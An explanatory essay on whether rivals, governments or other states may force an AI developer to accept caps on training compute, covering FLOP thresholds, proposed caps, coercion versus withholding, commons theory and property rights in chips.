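# May others force an AI developer to accept limits on training compute?

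## What is a training-compute cap, and what counts as refusing one?

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed such caps since 2023, mostly out of fear that the largest future models will help people build weapons, or will escape human control, before anyone knows how to make them safe. Much of the technical writing on caps is about how to detect breaches. A separate question is what would entitle rivals, governments or foreign states to force a cap on a developer that refuses it. Answering that question first requires defining what a cap limits and what forcing means.

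### Compute, FLOP and training runs

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model data, much of it text, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions slightly better. One complete training process is called a training run. The computer does all of this through arithmetic, and each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP (floating point is the format in which the chips store numbers). The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. "Compute" is a looser term for both processing power and the chips that supply it.

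Speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, likens total compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. The same chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), which is why developers link tens of thousands of chips together.

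Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. They can use training compute as a proxy because a developer can estimate it before the run begins. The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Heim and Koessler add that compute is practical to administer because the company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without learning the developer's secrets. Since compute costs money, a rule tied to large amounts of it also does not affect universities and small firms.

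They also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and the link between the two changes as training methods improve. By one estimate, the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by about two-thirds each year. A fixed FLOP limit therefore permits a more capable model every year.

### Thresholds that trigger duties and caps that forbid

Most existing laws that mention training compute use it to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 works the same way, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It mainly requires developers to publish a risk framework, report critical safety incidents within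 15 days and protect whistleblowers (Cahill 2026, *AI Legal Watch*). These laws let a company that meets its duties train as large a model as it can pay for, whereas a cap would forbid it to use more than a set amount of compute, however careful it is.

This difference affects how far arguments for using compute as a measure can support a cap. A threshold that catches a harmless model makes the developer spend some time and money on tests, while a cap stops the model from being trained at all. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, but they say that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer has to take. They accept precautionary measures tied to compute, as long as regulators can lift them when they prove unnecessary. Their paper is the standard defence of thresholds, and it gives little support to a permanent ban on training above a fixed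 amount of compute.

Supporters of a cap reply that a filter works too late for the most dangerous models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that the halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, because afterwards governments would also have to police its every use. (Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) They concede that nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous, and give this as a reason to set the limit low. The figures below therefore reflect how much uncertainty each proposer will accept, not a measured threshold of danger.

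Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight sets of proposals for international agreements and find that four give a number. The four are the draft treaty; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, which describes a global "pause button"; *A Narrow Path* (2025), a policy plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who has since revised it. A fifth number comes from a bill in the United States Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the bill's terms.

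| Proposal | Form | Training forbidden | Lighter control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Draft international agreement | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10²² |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Global pause mechanism | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | US bill | From 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules | The department's head would adjust the figure yearly |
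| *A Narrow Path* | Policy plan | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Licensing from 10²⁵ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Essay with a worked example | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Registration from 10²⁵ |

The draft treaty also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for additional training of an existing model, and *Keep the Future Human* would also cap the computing speed for running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would instead cap the share of a company's compute that goes into research on making models more capable.

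The loosest cap is a thousand times as high as the strictest. Heim and Koessler estimate that training runs grow about fourfold a year, so the gap amounts to about five years of growth. Existing models already exceed the strictest cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the draft treaty would bar anyone from training either again from scratch. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump and a critic of low cutoffs, puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he is right, a cap of 10²⁷ would hold the largest runs at about their current size, and a cap of 10²⁵ would rule out new runs even a fiftieth as large.

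### What the numbers mean in chips

The usual unit for such comparisons is Nvidia's H100, a later chip than the A100. In real training, an H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, around 40% of its theoretical peak, because it spends part of the time waiting for data and for other chips. The duration of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the combined useful FLOP/s of the chips.

The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and together deliver 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that rate, they would reach the treaty's monitoring line of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days (about a week if they could run at their theoretical peak) and its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years.

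A company with 100,000 H100s has 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s available. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, 10²⁵ in about three days, 10²⁶ in a month and 10²⁷, the loosest cap, in about 290 days. If the cap were set at one of these levels, an enforcer would have that long to interrupt a run before it exceeded the cap. Under a low cap, this is so little time that the enforcer would mostly have to act before the run starts, on evidence of what the developer intends or is able to do.

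### No cap is in force

As far as the public record shows, no binding cap on training compute is in force anywhere in December 2026. The Sanders–Casar bill is in committee in both chambers of Congress. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful models, but *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes these as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European threshold triggers duties, as explained above, and an early Chinese draft law used training compute only as one sign that a system needs stricter safety measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked for reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but forbade nothing, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

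The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, comes closest to giving an American regulator the power to impose a cap. It would let a federal centre for AI standards require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", a phrase that could well cover compute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford note in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. There is even less progress towards a cap internationally. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for the treaty they proposed did not exist.

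### Persuasion, incentives, withholding and coercion

People can try to keep a developer under a limit in several ways, only some of which amount to force.

Persuading a developer means giving it reasons and letting it decide. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down. Companies that disagreed could carry on as before, with at most some harm to their reputation.

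An incentive is a benefit that the developer, or the state behind it, had no claim to. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states that join the treaty they propose security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A state that declines is no worse off than before.

Withholding means declining to supply something the developer wants but has no right to receive. For example, the United States keeps its most advanced chips from many Chinese developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole those developers had used to rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

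Coercion means making someone comply through force, legal penalties or a threat to leave them worse off than they are entitled to be. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The order applied to finished models and did not cap training compute, but it shows a government overriding a developer's decision.

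The difference between withholding and coercion matters a great deal morally, because a supplier who turns down a customer uses its own freedom, while someone who coerces takes away another's. Whether an act is coercive depends on what the developer is entitled to, which can't be settled by the act's effect on the developer's plans. A chip maker that declines next year's order is withholding, but one that breaks a signed contract takes away something it owes. Several of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, which would let an outsider shut down chips that a developer has already paid for. Shutting them down looks like coercion, unless the developer accepted the kill switch when it bought the chips.

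The same measure can also be withholding for one party and coercion for another. An export control merely withholds American chips from a Chinese developer, since the developer has no obvious right to them, but it coerces Nvidia, which may face penalties for selling them.

Refusing to supply a developer is harder to distinguish from forcing it when there are few suppliers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those chips. If suppliers like these turn a developer away, it may have no alternative, and the refusal can end a training run just as a court order can. The developer will say that a refusal nobody can get around amounts to force. The supplier can reply that being the only seller does not by itself oblige it to sell. Who is right depends on what people owe each other when a good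 is scarce and necessary, which the definition of coercion alone cannot settle.

### Four ways to refuse

A refusing developer is a company, or a state acting as one, that will not accept a cap that others have set or agreed on. Some developers will say that they accept the cap but dispute how their compute is counted. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) show how much room there is for such disputes in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its model V3. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful "teacher" model from which V3 had partly learned. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a teacher and 6 × 10²⁴ on the model it means to release. The developer is under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP if only the second run counts, but its total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ exceeds the cap if both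 do.

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a project uses, except for freely available outside resources and work that only reduces risk. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run because, they argue, later fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. An auditor or a court should settle good-faith disputes over such rules. A developer refuses a cap when it knows how compute is counted and exceeds the limit anyway, openly or in secret.

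Refusals also differ in what stands behind the cap, and four cases cover most of the ground.

The *lawful refuser* is a developer that has refused a request to cap its training compute, in a country where no law imposes a cap. The request, for example to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, may have come from scientists, the public or its competitors. Every developer that declines such a request today is in this position. It breaks no rule, so anyone who wants to restrain it has to find grounds outside the law, such as the danger it creates or a claim that others have on the chips.

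The *lawbreaker* defies a cap that its own country has enacted. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill and a company began a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP during the pause, the company would be breaking a law that courts and police could enforce. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that executives could face up to 20 years in prison and that companies could lose the federal charter the bill would require. The dispute here is whether the state may make such a law and how harshly it may enforce it.

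Suppose next that five of the six leading companies sign a contract to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP and the sixth stays out. This *holdout* breaks no law either, but here the other companies have given something up. The holdout benefits from their restraint in two ways, since it shares in whatever safety the pact brings and its competitors have slowed down. It can reply that it never promised to limit its own compute.

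The *sheltered developer* operates from a non-party, a state that has not joined an international agreement on a cap, and that state's government protects it or runs the project itself. Courts and police in the member countries cannot reach it directly. Any action they take against the developer also affects a government that has its own claim to be left alone. The draft treaty does provide for pressure on such states, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

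A company can move from one of these positions to another while planning the same training run. A lawful refuser becomes a lawbreaker when a statutory cap takes effect, and it becomes a sheltered developer if it ships its chips to a country outside the agreement.

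## Is computing power a commons?

Chips are ordinary private goods, which a group holds in common only where it has set up an arrangement for doing so. If people did hold computing power in common, they could restrain a developer that refused a training-compute cap because it would be taking something that partly belonged to them. The villages around a fishing ground may turn away a boat that takes more than its share for the same reason. Enforcers would then not have to prove that any particular training run was dangerous. Although computing power is not a commons by default, all developers do draw on a shared resource when they take risks, because there is a limit to how much total risk everyone else can tolerate.

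### Two tests

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its holder can, at a reasonable cost, keep other people from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. In 1954 Paul Samuelson used these properties to separate private goods, which have both, from public goods, which have neither. James Buchanan later added club goods, which are excludable but not rival, and in 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources, which are rival but not excludable. The Ostroms also treated both properties as matters of degree.

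| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private goods: food, cars | Club goods: theatres, private clubs |
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts |

A common-pool resource is a kind of good, while a commons is a way of running one. A fishery is a common-pool resource whether it belongs to a state, a company, a community or nobody. A group can also run a private good as a commons. Five farmers who buy a tractor and draw up a rota hold it in common, even though it would be easy to keep others from using it. We therefore need to ask both whether it is hard to keep people from using computing power and whether some group has made rules for holding it jointly.

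### Chips and data centres

A chip easily passes both tests, for reasons set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long study by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. Anyone who wants to run a computation must have a chip or rent time on one. The holder can shut others out by disconnecting the chip from the network or the power supply. Hackers sometimes get in, but an operator who notices them can remove them. A chip also has a limited speed, so one developer's use leaves less capacity for anyone else. By contrast, anyone can copy a published research paper or dataset at almost no cost, and copying takes nothing from the original.

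Sastry and colleagues cite the excludability of compute as part of their case that governments can steer AI through its hardware. A regulator can order a holder to withhold compute only if the holder is able to withhold it. But excludability also counts against treating compute like a fishery. People who share a fishery need a common limit largely because they can't keep others out. Holders of chips can keep others from using them, which makes a cap practical to enforce but also means that chips are not a common-pool resource.

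A data centre is not a commons. Its owner controls entry to both the building and the machines. Many tenants may share the building, but each has its own contract with the owner and none has a vote on how the place operates. How rival the computing power is depends on how much of it is in use. When the data centre is half empty, one more customer barely affects the others. Once every chip is busy, any hour that goes to one customer comes from another.

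The world's total supply of chips looks more like a shared stock. Sastry and colleagues describe it as inelastic, meaning that manufacturers cannot expand it quickly. The machines that print the most advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A developer that buys 100,000 chips this year therefore leaves fewer for its rivals. But the same is true of any private good in short supply, such as flats in a crowded city, and in both cases a seller decides who gets the next one. Scarcity may still give others some claim on a company's chips, which is a question about the limits of ownership, but it would be an odd basis for a training-compute cap. A cap limits the size of a training run without redistributing the chips, so the owner can use them for several smaller runs and those who could not get chips still have none.

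### The electricity grid

Electricity is closer to a common-pool resource. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, calls energy "unambiguously rival" and treats the strain that data centres put on grids as a classic commons problem. He cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The agency expects them to use about 945 terawatt-hours, or 3%, by 2030.

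Electricity delivered to a customer is a private good, because a utility can refuse a connection or cut off a customer who does not pay. The grid's spare capacity is harder to divide among customers. They all rely on it, and when a large new load uses it up, nearby households cannot opt out of the shortage or the higher bills.

Those households, or a regulator acting for them, therefore have a good reason to limit how much power a data centre draws. The limit would be set in megawatts for a particular place and hour. It would permit a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at a site with its own power station, but might postpone a small, harmless run on a hot evening in a crowded region. It would also apply to running finished models, which does not count towards a training-compute cap. Grid users thus have a claim over power use, and limits based on that claim would match a cap on training compute only by accident.

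### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The idea that people must be made to limit their use of a shared resource owes much to *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders use it, and one more cow earns its owner $10 while the grass it eats costs the ten of them $15 in total. The owner bears only a tenth of that cost, so he gains $8.50 by adding the cow. If all ten herders do the same, each earns $10 but loses $15. None of them has miscalculated, and a herder who removed his extra cow while the others kept theirs would lose another $8.50. In Hardin's view, such a resource needs either private owners or an outside authority that can compel restraint.

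The first remedy, ownership, is already in place for chips. A company that wastes its own chip-hours pays for the waste itself, so if developers are overusing a shared resource, it is something other than the hardware.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on the commons, objected that Hardin had described a resource without rules and mistaken it for shared ownership in general. Most shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems have members and rules. Ostrom's colleagues compared 229 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that farmer-run systems tended to produce more rice, distribute water more fairly and stay in better repair than government-run ones.

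Ostrom also tested Hardin's reasoning in the laboratory, with Roy Gardner and James Walker. Eight players each received *e* tokens and divided them between a safe investment, which paid *w* per token, and a shared pool. A player who put *x* tokens into the pool earned

*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*) · *F*(*X*)

where *X* is the total that all eight put in and *F*(*X*) is the pool's whole yield. The temptation lies in the fraction *x*/*X*. By adding a token, a player gets a larger fraction of the yield, partly at the expense of the other seven, and so it pays to keep adding tokens after the group as a whole has begun to lose. The players would have earned most with 36 tokens in the pool. Standard theory predicted 64, and players who could not talk to each other put in even more. Once they could talk, they did far better, although nothing bound them to their promises. Groups that talked and then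 chose their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible result.

A later experiment in Colombia bears on caps more directly. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues had villagers play a similar game about time spent in a forest. In five villages, the players could talk. In five others, the experimenters announced a limit and a penalty, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in each round. Villagers under the imposed limit took more than those who had only talked. This is one experiment among people who knew each other, but it suggests that limits imposed from outside with little inspection may work less well than discussion.

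Ostrom drew eight design principles from the arrangements that had lasted longest. The resource and the group that may use it have clear boundaries. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more. Most of the people affected by the rules have a say in changing them. Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves. Sanctions start low and rise for repeat offenders. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The government accepts the group's right to make its own rules, and large systems have smaller ones nested inside them. Other researchers reviewed over 100 studies that had tested the principles and found that about two-thirds supported them. Ostrom never claimed that groups always succeed, and many fail. Hardin's prediction holds up fairly well among strangers who cannot communicate.

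### How a cluster becomes a commons

Garrido-Merchán divides the inputs to AI into five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and asks how far existing institutions run each one by Ostrom's principles. He calls compute "the most clearly rival of the five layers". Because compute is easy to meter and withhold, he expects exclusion to be the default, and he considers it the layer where a commons is hardest to sustain.

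He nevertheless counts compute among the layers that people can treat as a commons, because one person's use leaves less for another. That is only half of the technical definition of a common-pool resource, and ordinary private goods also meet it. His claim makes more sense as one about institutions. He defines a commons-governed arrangement as one in which a defined community pools a resource and sets its own rules for it, as opposed to private control by one party or commands from a legislature. On that definition, chips become a commons only when a community pools and governs them this way. A cap enacted by Congress would not turn compute into a commons, because it would be ordinary regulation of other people's property.

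The nearest things to a compute commons today are government-funded computing facilities. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a survey of these facilities for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, finds that most serve academic researchers.

The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot, is meant to give researchers publicly funded computing and data through one portal. It has an advisory structure, but administrators decide who is eligible and how much time each project gets, so Garrido-Merchán calls it a "state-anchored quasi-commons."

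The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, founded in 2018, pools publicly owned supercomputers across European states. National centres work under an EU-level coordinating body, and since a 2024 reform the programme has also set up "AI Factories", which offer European users capacity for training AI models. The undertaking is the clearest case in computing of Ostrom's nested layers of governance, but its users do not govern it.

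The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource supplies domestic researchers with hardware designed for AI. India, by contrast, also gives out vouchers that users spend with commercial cloud companies. Under a voucher scheme, the public pays for the computing, but the chips remain private property.

Garrido-Merchán concedes that most shared arrangements in AI can punish a user who breaks the rules only by excluding them, which is too blunt by Ostrom's standard. The operator of a shared computing facility could impose milder penalties, such as pausing a job or deducting hours from the user's next allotment. He also concedes that public facilities can relieve a shortage of compute while leaving all the decisions with a few officials, and that a group that shares its chips may train a model that someone then restricts access to. He describes his ratings of how well AI institutions meet Ostrom's eight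 principles as a map and not a measurement.

Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore conditions on who may use public compute and for what. One condition could be a maximum size for training runs. A public owner that set this limit would be capping compute on its own machines without coercing anybody, and a researcher who wanted a larger run could look for computing time elsewhere.

### A member who wants more than its share

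Suppose five companies buy a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips and agree to share it equally. In a year the cluster provides 87.6 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 8,760 hours), so each member has about 17.5 million. At a useful speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, that is enough for a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One member now wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice its share, and the other four refuse.

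The refusal may ruin the member's plans, but it does not coerce the member, which still has every hour it was entitled to. The member is also an owner of the cluster, but it owns only a fifth, under rules it signed, and the extra hours belong to the other four. They are deciding how to use their own property, like someone who shares a holiday house and will not give up her weeks in it.

The story would involve coercion if the four cut the member's share to 10 million hours in the middle of the year and no rule allowed this, because they would be taking hours that belonged to the member. It would also be coercion to threaten to cut the member's share unless it dropped a project on its own chips, because the four would be using the member's hours to control what it did outside the cluster. A penalty that the rules provide for, such as a loss of hours after repeated overuse, would not be coercion,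 because the member accepted its share on those terms.

Unlike this member, a developer that refuses a cap trains on chips it has bought or rents from a willing supplier. It asks nothing of the people who want to cap it, so they can't limit its training by refusing it hours on their own machines. As owners, they have authority only over those machines.

### Risk as the shared resource

Safety from a catastrophe is a public good because it fails both of the economists' tests. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control, a country could not count on keeping the danger outside its borders. One person's safety also does not use up another's. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes a statement to this effect from an international dialogue in Venice, which called for global governance of AI risks. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI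 Safety as a Global Public Good*, draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether the label is useful.

Calling safety a public good helps explain why developers spend too little on it, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions while the whole world shares the benefit. The label is less useful for justifying restraining them, because someone who fails to contribute to a public good has not yet taken anything from anyone.

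Thinking about risk instead of safety makes it easier to see what a developer uses up. Clean air is a public good, but the atmosphere can absorb only so much smoke, and each factory uses up some of that capacity. Ostrom listed the global atmosphere among the common-pool resources. Suppose people would tolerate a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years, and each large training programme adds an independent 0.3%. Three programmes bring the total to about 0.9%, and a fourth brings it to about 1.2%, which is more than people will accept. Tolerable risk is therefore rival, because whatever one developer uses leaves less for the others. It is also hard to stop a developer from using it without controlling the developer's chips. A cap would limit how much risk developers can add by limiting their chips, which are easy to withhold.

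Hardin's arithmetic fits the risks of larger models much better than it fits hardware, because a developer collects the income from a larger model while almost everyone it endangers has no share in the company. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that even the likely winners of a race to build advanced AI would be better off without it, because they cannot escape a catastrophe, do not know beforehand that they will win, and may not keep their lead. Fear makes the race worse, because falling behind looks certain and immediate to a company, while a catastrophe is only possible and lies in the future. The paper scores the severity of such traps on its own index. It gives AI about 3,981, or about 1,000 if developers discount the catastrophic risks, a score the paper calls comparable to those of climate change and bank runs. The paper's reasoning does not depend on these scores, which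 are only as reliable as the index.

A developer that refuses the limits has good answers to this. The 1% is a judgement, not a measurement like the amount of grass in a pasture, and the developer may well ask who made it. The 0.3% is even more doubtful, because nobody knows how to measure the risk a single programme adds. Training compute is only a rough proxy for it, and a model that helps other people defend themselves might even lower the total. The risks are probably not independent. Developers copy each other's methods and may all make the same mistake, in which case the fourth programme adds less risk than simple addition would imply.

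Even if everyone accepted the numbers, those imposing a limit would have to explain why the fourth developer should stop when the first three used up most of the room. Groups that share forests and fisheries have settled this question in many ways. Ostrom's team found 112 rules about what users may take and when, some of which allotted shares by landholding, past use or lottery. A training-compute cap is a crude rule of this kind. It sets the same ceiling for every run but ignores the number of runs, so a developer may do ten runs just below the ceiling but not one just above it.

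Some of Ostrom's principles carry over to risk easily. Sastry and colleagues count only tens of organisations at the frontier of AI, so the group of users has a fairly clear boundary, and monitors can count chips. Giving the users a say is harder. The farmers who take water from a canal are also the ones whose fields dry out, so a rule that suits them suits nearly everyone concerned. In AI, a few dozen developers create the risk and several billion people bear it. Counting only the developers as users leaves most of the people in danger out of self-government, while counting everyone at risk makes the group so large that it can hardly act except through governments. Graduated sanctions are also a problem. A fisher who takes too much once gets a warning, and the fish recover, but the first serious breach of a compute cap could lead to catastrophe. Enforcers would therefore want to act early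 and firmly, before they could prove the danger.

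## Does owning the chips settle who may decide how they are used?

Owning chips gives a developer wide authority over them, but both the law and the main theories of property limit that authority. A developer that refuses a cap on training compute can say that it owns the chips, and this is usually true, since chips are ordinary private goods. Some critics reply that the public has a share in the chips, but this is weak support for a cap. Others argue much more convincingly that ownership never included a right to train whatever the owner likes.

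### A bundle of rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights that different people can hold. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré drew up the best-known list in 1961. It includes the rights to possess a thing, use it, decide who else may use it, take income from it, sell or destroy it, and keep it safe from confiscation. A landlord who lets a flat temporarily gives up the right to live there but can still sell it. Similarly, a cloud company keeps its chips while its customers decide what to compute on them.

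A cap on training compute removes only one of the owner's rights, the right to train models above the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a company that owned 100,000 H100 chips (about $3 billion at 2025 prices) could still rent them out, sell them, borrow against them, run finished models on them and train any number of models below the cap. Nobody else would gain a right to use the chips. Supporters of a cap therefore don't have to show that they own the chips, just as a council can set a speed limit without owning the cars.

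Owners already face many limits of this sort. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, cites profit taxes and safety rules that stop factory owners from having workers use machines dangerously. CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* describes seven bills from September 2026 on data centres' use of electricity, land and water, none of which transfers ownership of a data centre.

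The owner can reply that one use may be worth more than all the others combined. If driving were banned, motorists would still own their cars but would have very little reason to want them. Treating ownership as a bundle of rights shows that limiting how property is used differs from transferring it to someone else, but the limit still needs a justification.

### Locke's proviso and the public's money

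John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the earth originally belonged to everyone in common, and that people came to own parts of it by working on them, as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. Drinking from a river wrongs nobody, because others still have a whole river. Scarce chips seem to fail this condition, since a developer that buys 100,000 of them leaves too few for its rivals.

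But Locke was writing about things that nobody had made. Silicon is plentiful, and nearly all of a chip's value comes from design and manufacture. Many chips exist only because large buyers ordered them. Locke's condition applies more naturally to the land and water that a data centre uses. Even there, it would entitle people left without enough to a share or to compensation, and a limit on the size of training runs would give them neither.

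Taxpayers have a more recent claim. Henry's *Lame duck data center legislation* (2026) reports that Ohio gave up almost $1.57 billion in one year through sales-tax exemptions for data-centre equipment and building materials, nearly 12 times what officials had first expected. According to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026), such exemptions will cover anything Amazon, Meta and Google build in the state until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively.

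However, a tax exemption does not make taxpayers part owners of the data center. A state can require shares or a limit on training runs as a condition of an exemption, but it can't add that condition after signing the contract. It could attach a limit to future exemptions without coercing anyone, because no company has a right to a tax break. A developer that could afford the tax could then decline the exemption and train whatever it liked.

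Developers also depend on public knowledge, including decades of government-funded research. So do drug companies, farmers and most other businesses. If that dependence gave the public authority over chips, it would give the public similar authority over almost everything anyone makes.

### Furendal's case for collective ownership

Markus Furendal, a political scientist at Stockholm University, reconstructs the arguments for collective ownership of AI, which he takes to include anything from public funds that hold shares in AI companies to nationalisation. He writes more about companies and their models than about chips, but the arguments would also cover chips because they are among the companies' main assets.

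One argument from justice starts with training data. Companies could pay licence fees to an artist such as Greg Rutkowski, whose fantasy pictures image generators often imitated. Licences would not work for most people, because one person's data is worth almost nothing until a company combines it with everyone else's. Many people also gave up their data under contracts that predate the idea of training data. Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, sold AI developers access to its users' answers. When the users complained, it pointed to a clause in its terms of service. Furendal therefore prefers to treat data as a digital commons that companies have enclosed, as landowners once enclosed common fields. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that private ownership of land created a debt to everyone who had lost access to it, and he proposed paying that debt as a grant to each person at 21.

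A sceptic would object that copying data leaves it in place for others, so an AI company is like someone who builds a power station on a stream and owns the electricity while the water flows on. Furendal answers that the data will never again be so easy to exploit. Leading companies have reportedly already used most of the good human writing online, and AI-generated text is now filling the web and undercutting the news sites that paid people to write.

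Furendal concedes that even if this answer succeeds, it shows only that the public deserves compensation, which a tax or a basic income could provide without any change of ownership. The answer supports a cap on training compute even less, because someone with a claim to part of the profits from a training run has, if anything, a reason to want the run to go ahead.

His other argument from justice begins with automation, which may shift income away from wages. Income tax on wages pays for much of the welfare state. If public funds held shares in AI companies, displaced workers would receive dividends as part-owners, and many voters might accept this more readily than a new tax.

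The arguments from democracy bear more directly on the dispute over caps because they concern who makes decisions. A few executives and engineers choose what kind of AI to build, and no voter authorised them to choose for everyone else. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing companies. But voters can already control a particular decision through legislation, since Congress could cap training compute without owning any chips.

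Furendal replies that legislation may stop working. Companies that grow rich enough can lobby against rules or threaten to move jobs elsewhere, until lawmakers no longer dare to regulate them. Public owners with seats on the board would then have influence that outside regulators had lost. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling when it rests on this danger. That version of the case also matters most for a cap on training compute, since developers might become strong enough to block one.

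Bill Blessing, an Ohio state senator, told WVXU that lobbying by business and labour may be to blame if reform of data-centre incentives stalls again. But Ohio voters were still able to act locally. In November 2026 they approved every local ballot measure to restrict or block data centres, 21 of them by WVXU's count and 18 by Henry's.

Collective ownership would not necessarily lead to restraint either. When critics say that it would slow innovation, Furendal replies that private research already relies on public research and that the pace of progress should be decided democratically. He accepts that voters might choose to go fast. He cites the Manhattan Project as proof that public bodies can carry out huge research efforts, but it also shows that they can build very dangerous things in a race. He mentions the danger of AI itself only briefly. He notes that a risk to human existence would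 be a reason to control access to compute, but that reason does not depend on who owns the chips.

### The owner's case

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the owner's side its best-known theory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his view, people are entitled to what they acquired justly from nature or received through a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, even if the resulting distribution looks unfair. The only other source of entitlement is the correction of a past injustice. In the case of AI chips, the manufacturer bought the raw materials, Nvidia bought the chips from the manufacturer, and the developer bought them from Nvidia with money from willing investors and customers. If every step was voluntary, Nozick's theory implies that strangers have no claim to the chips.

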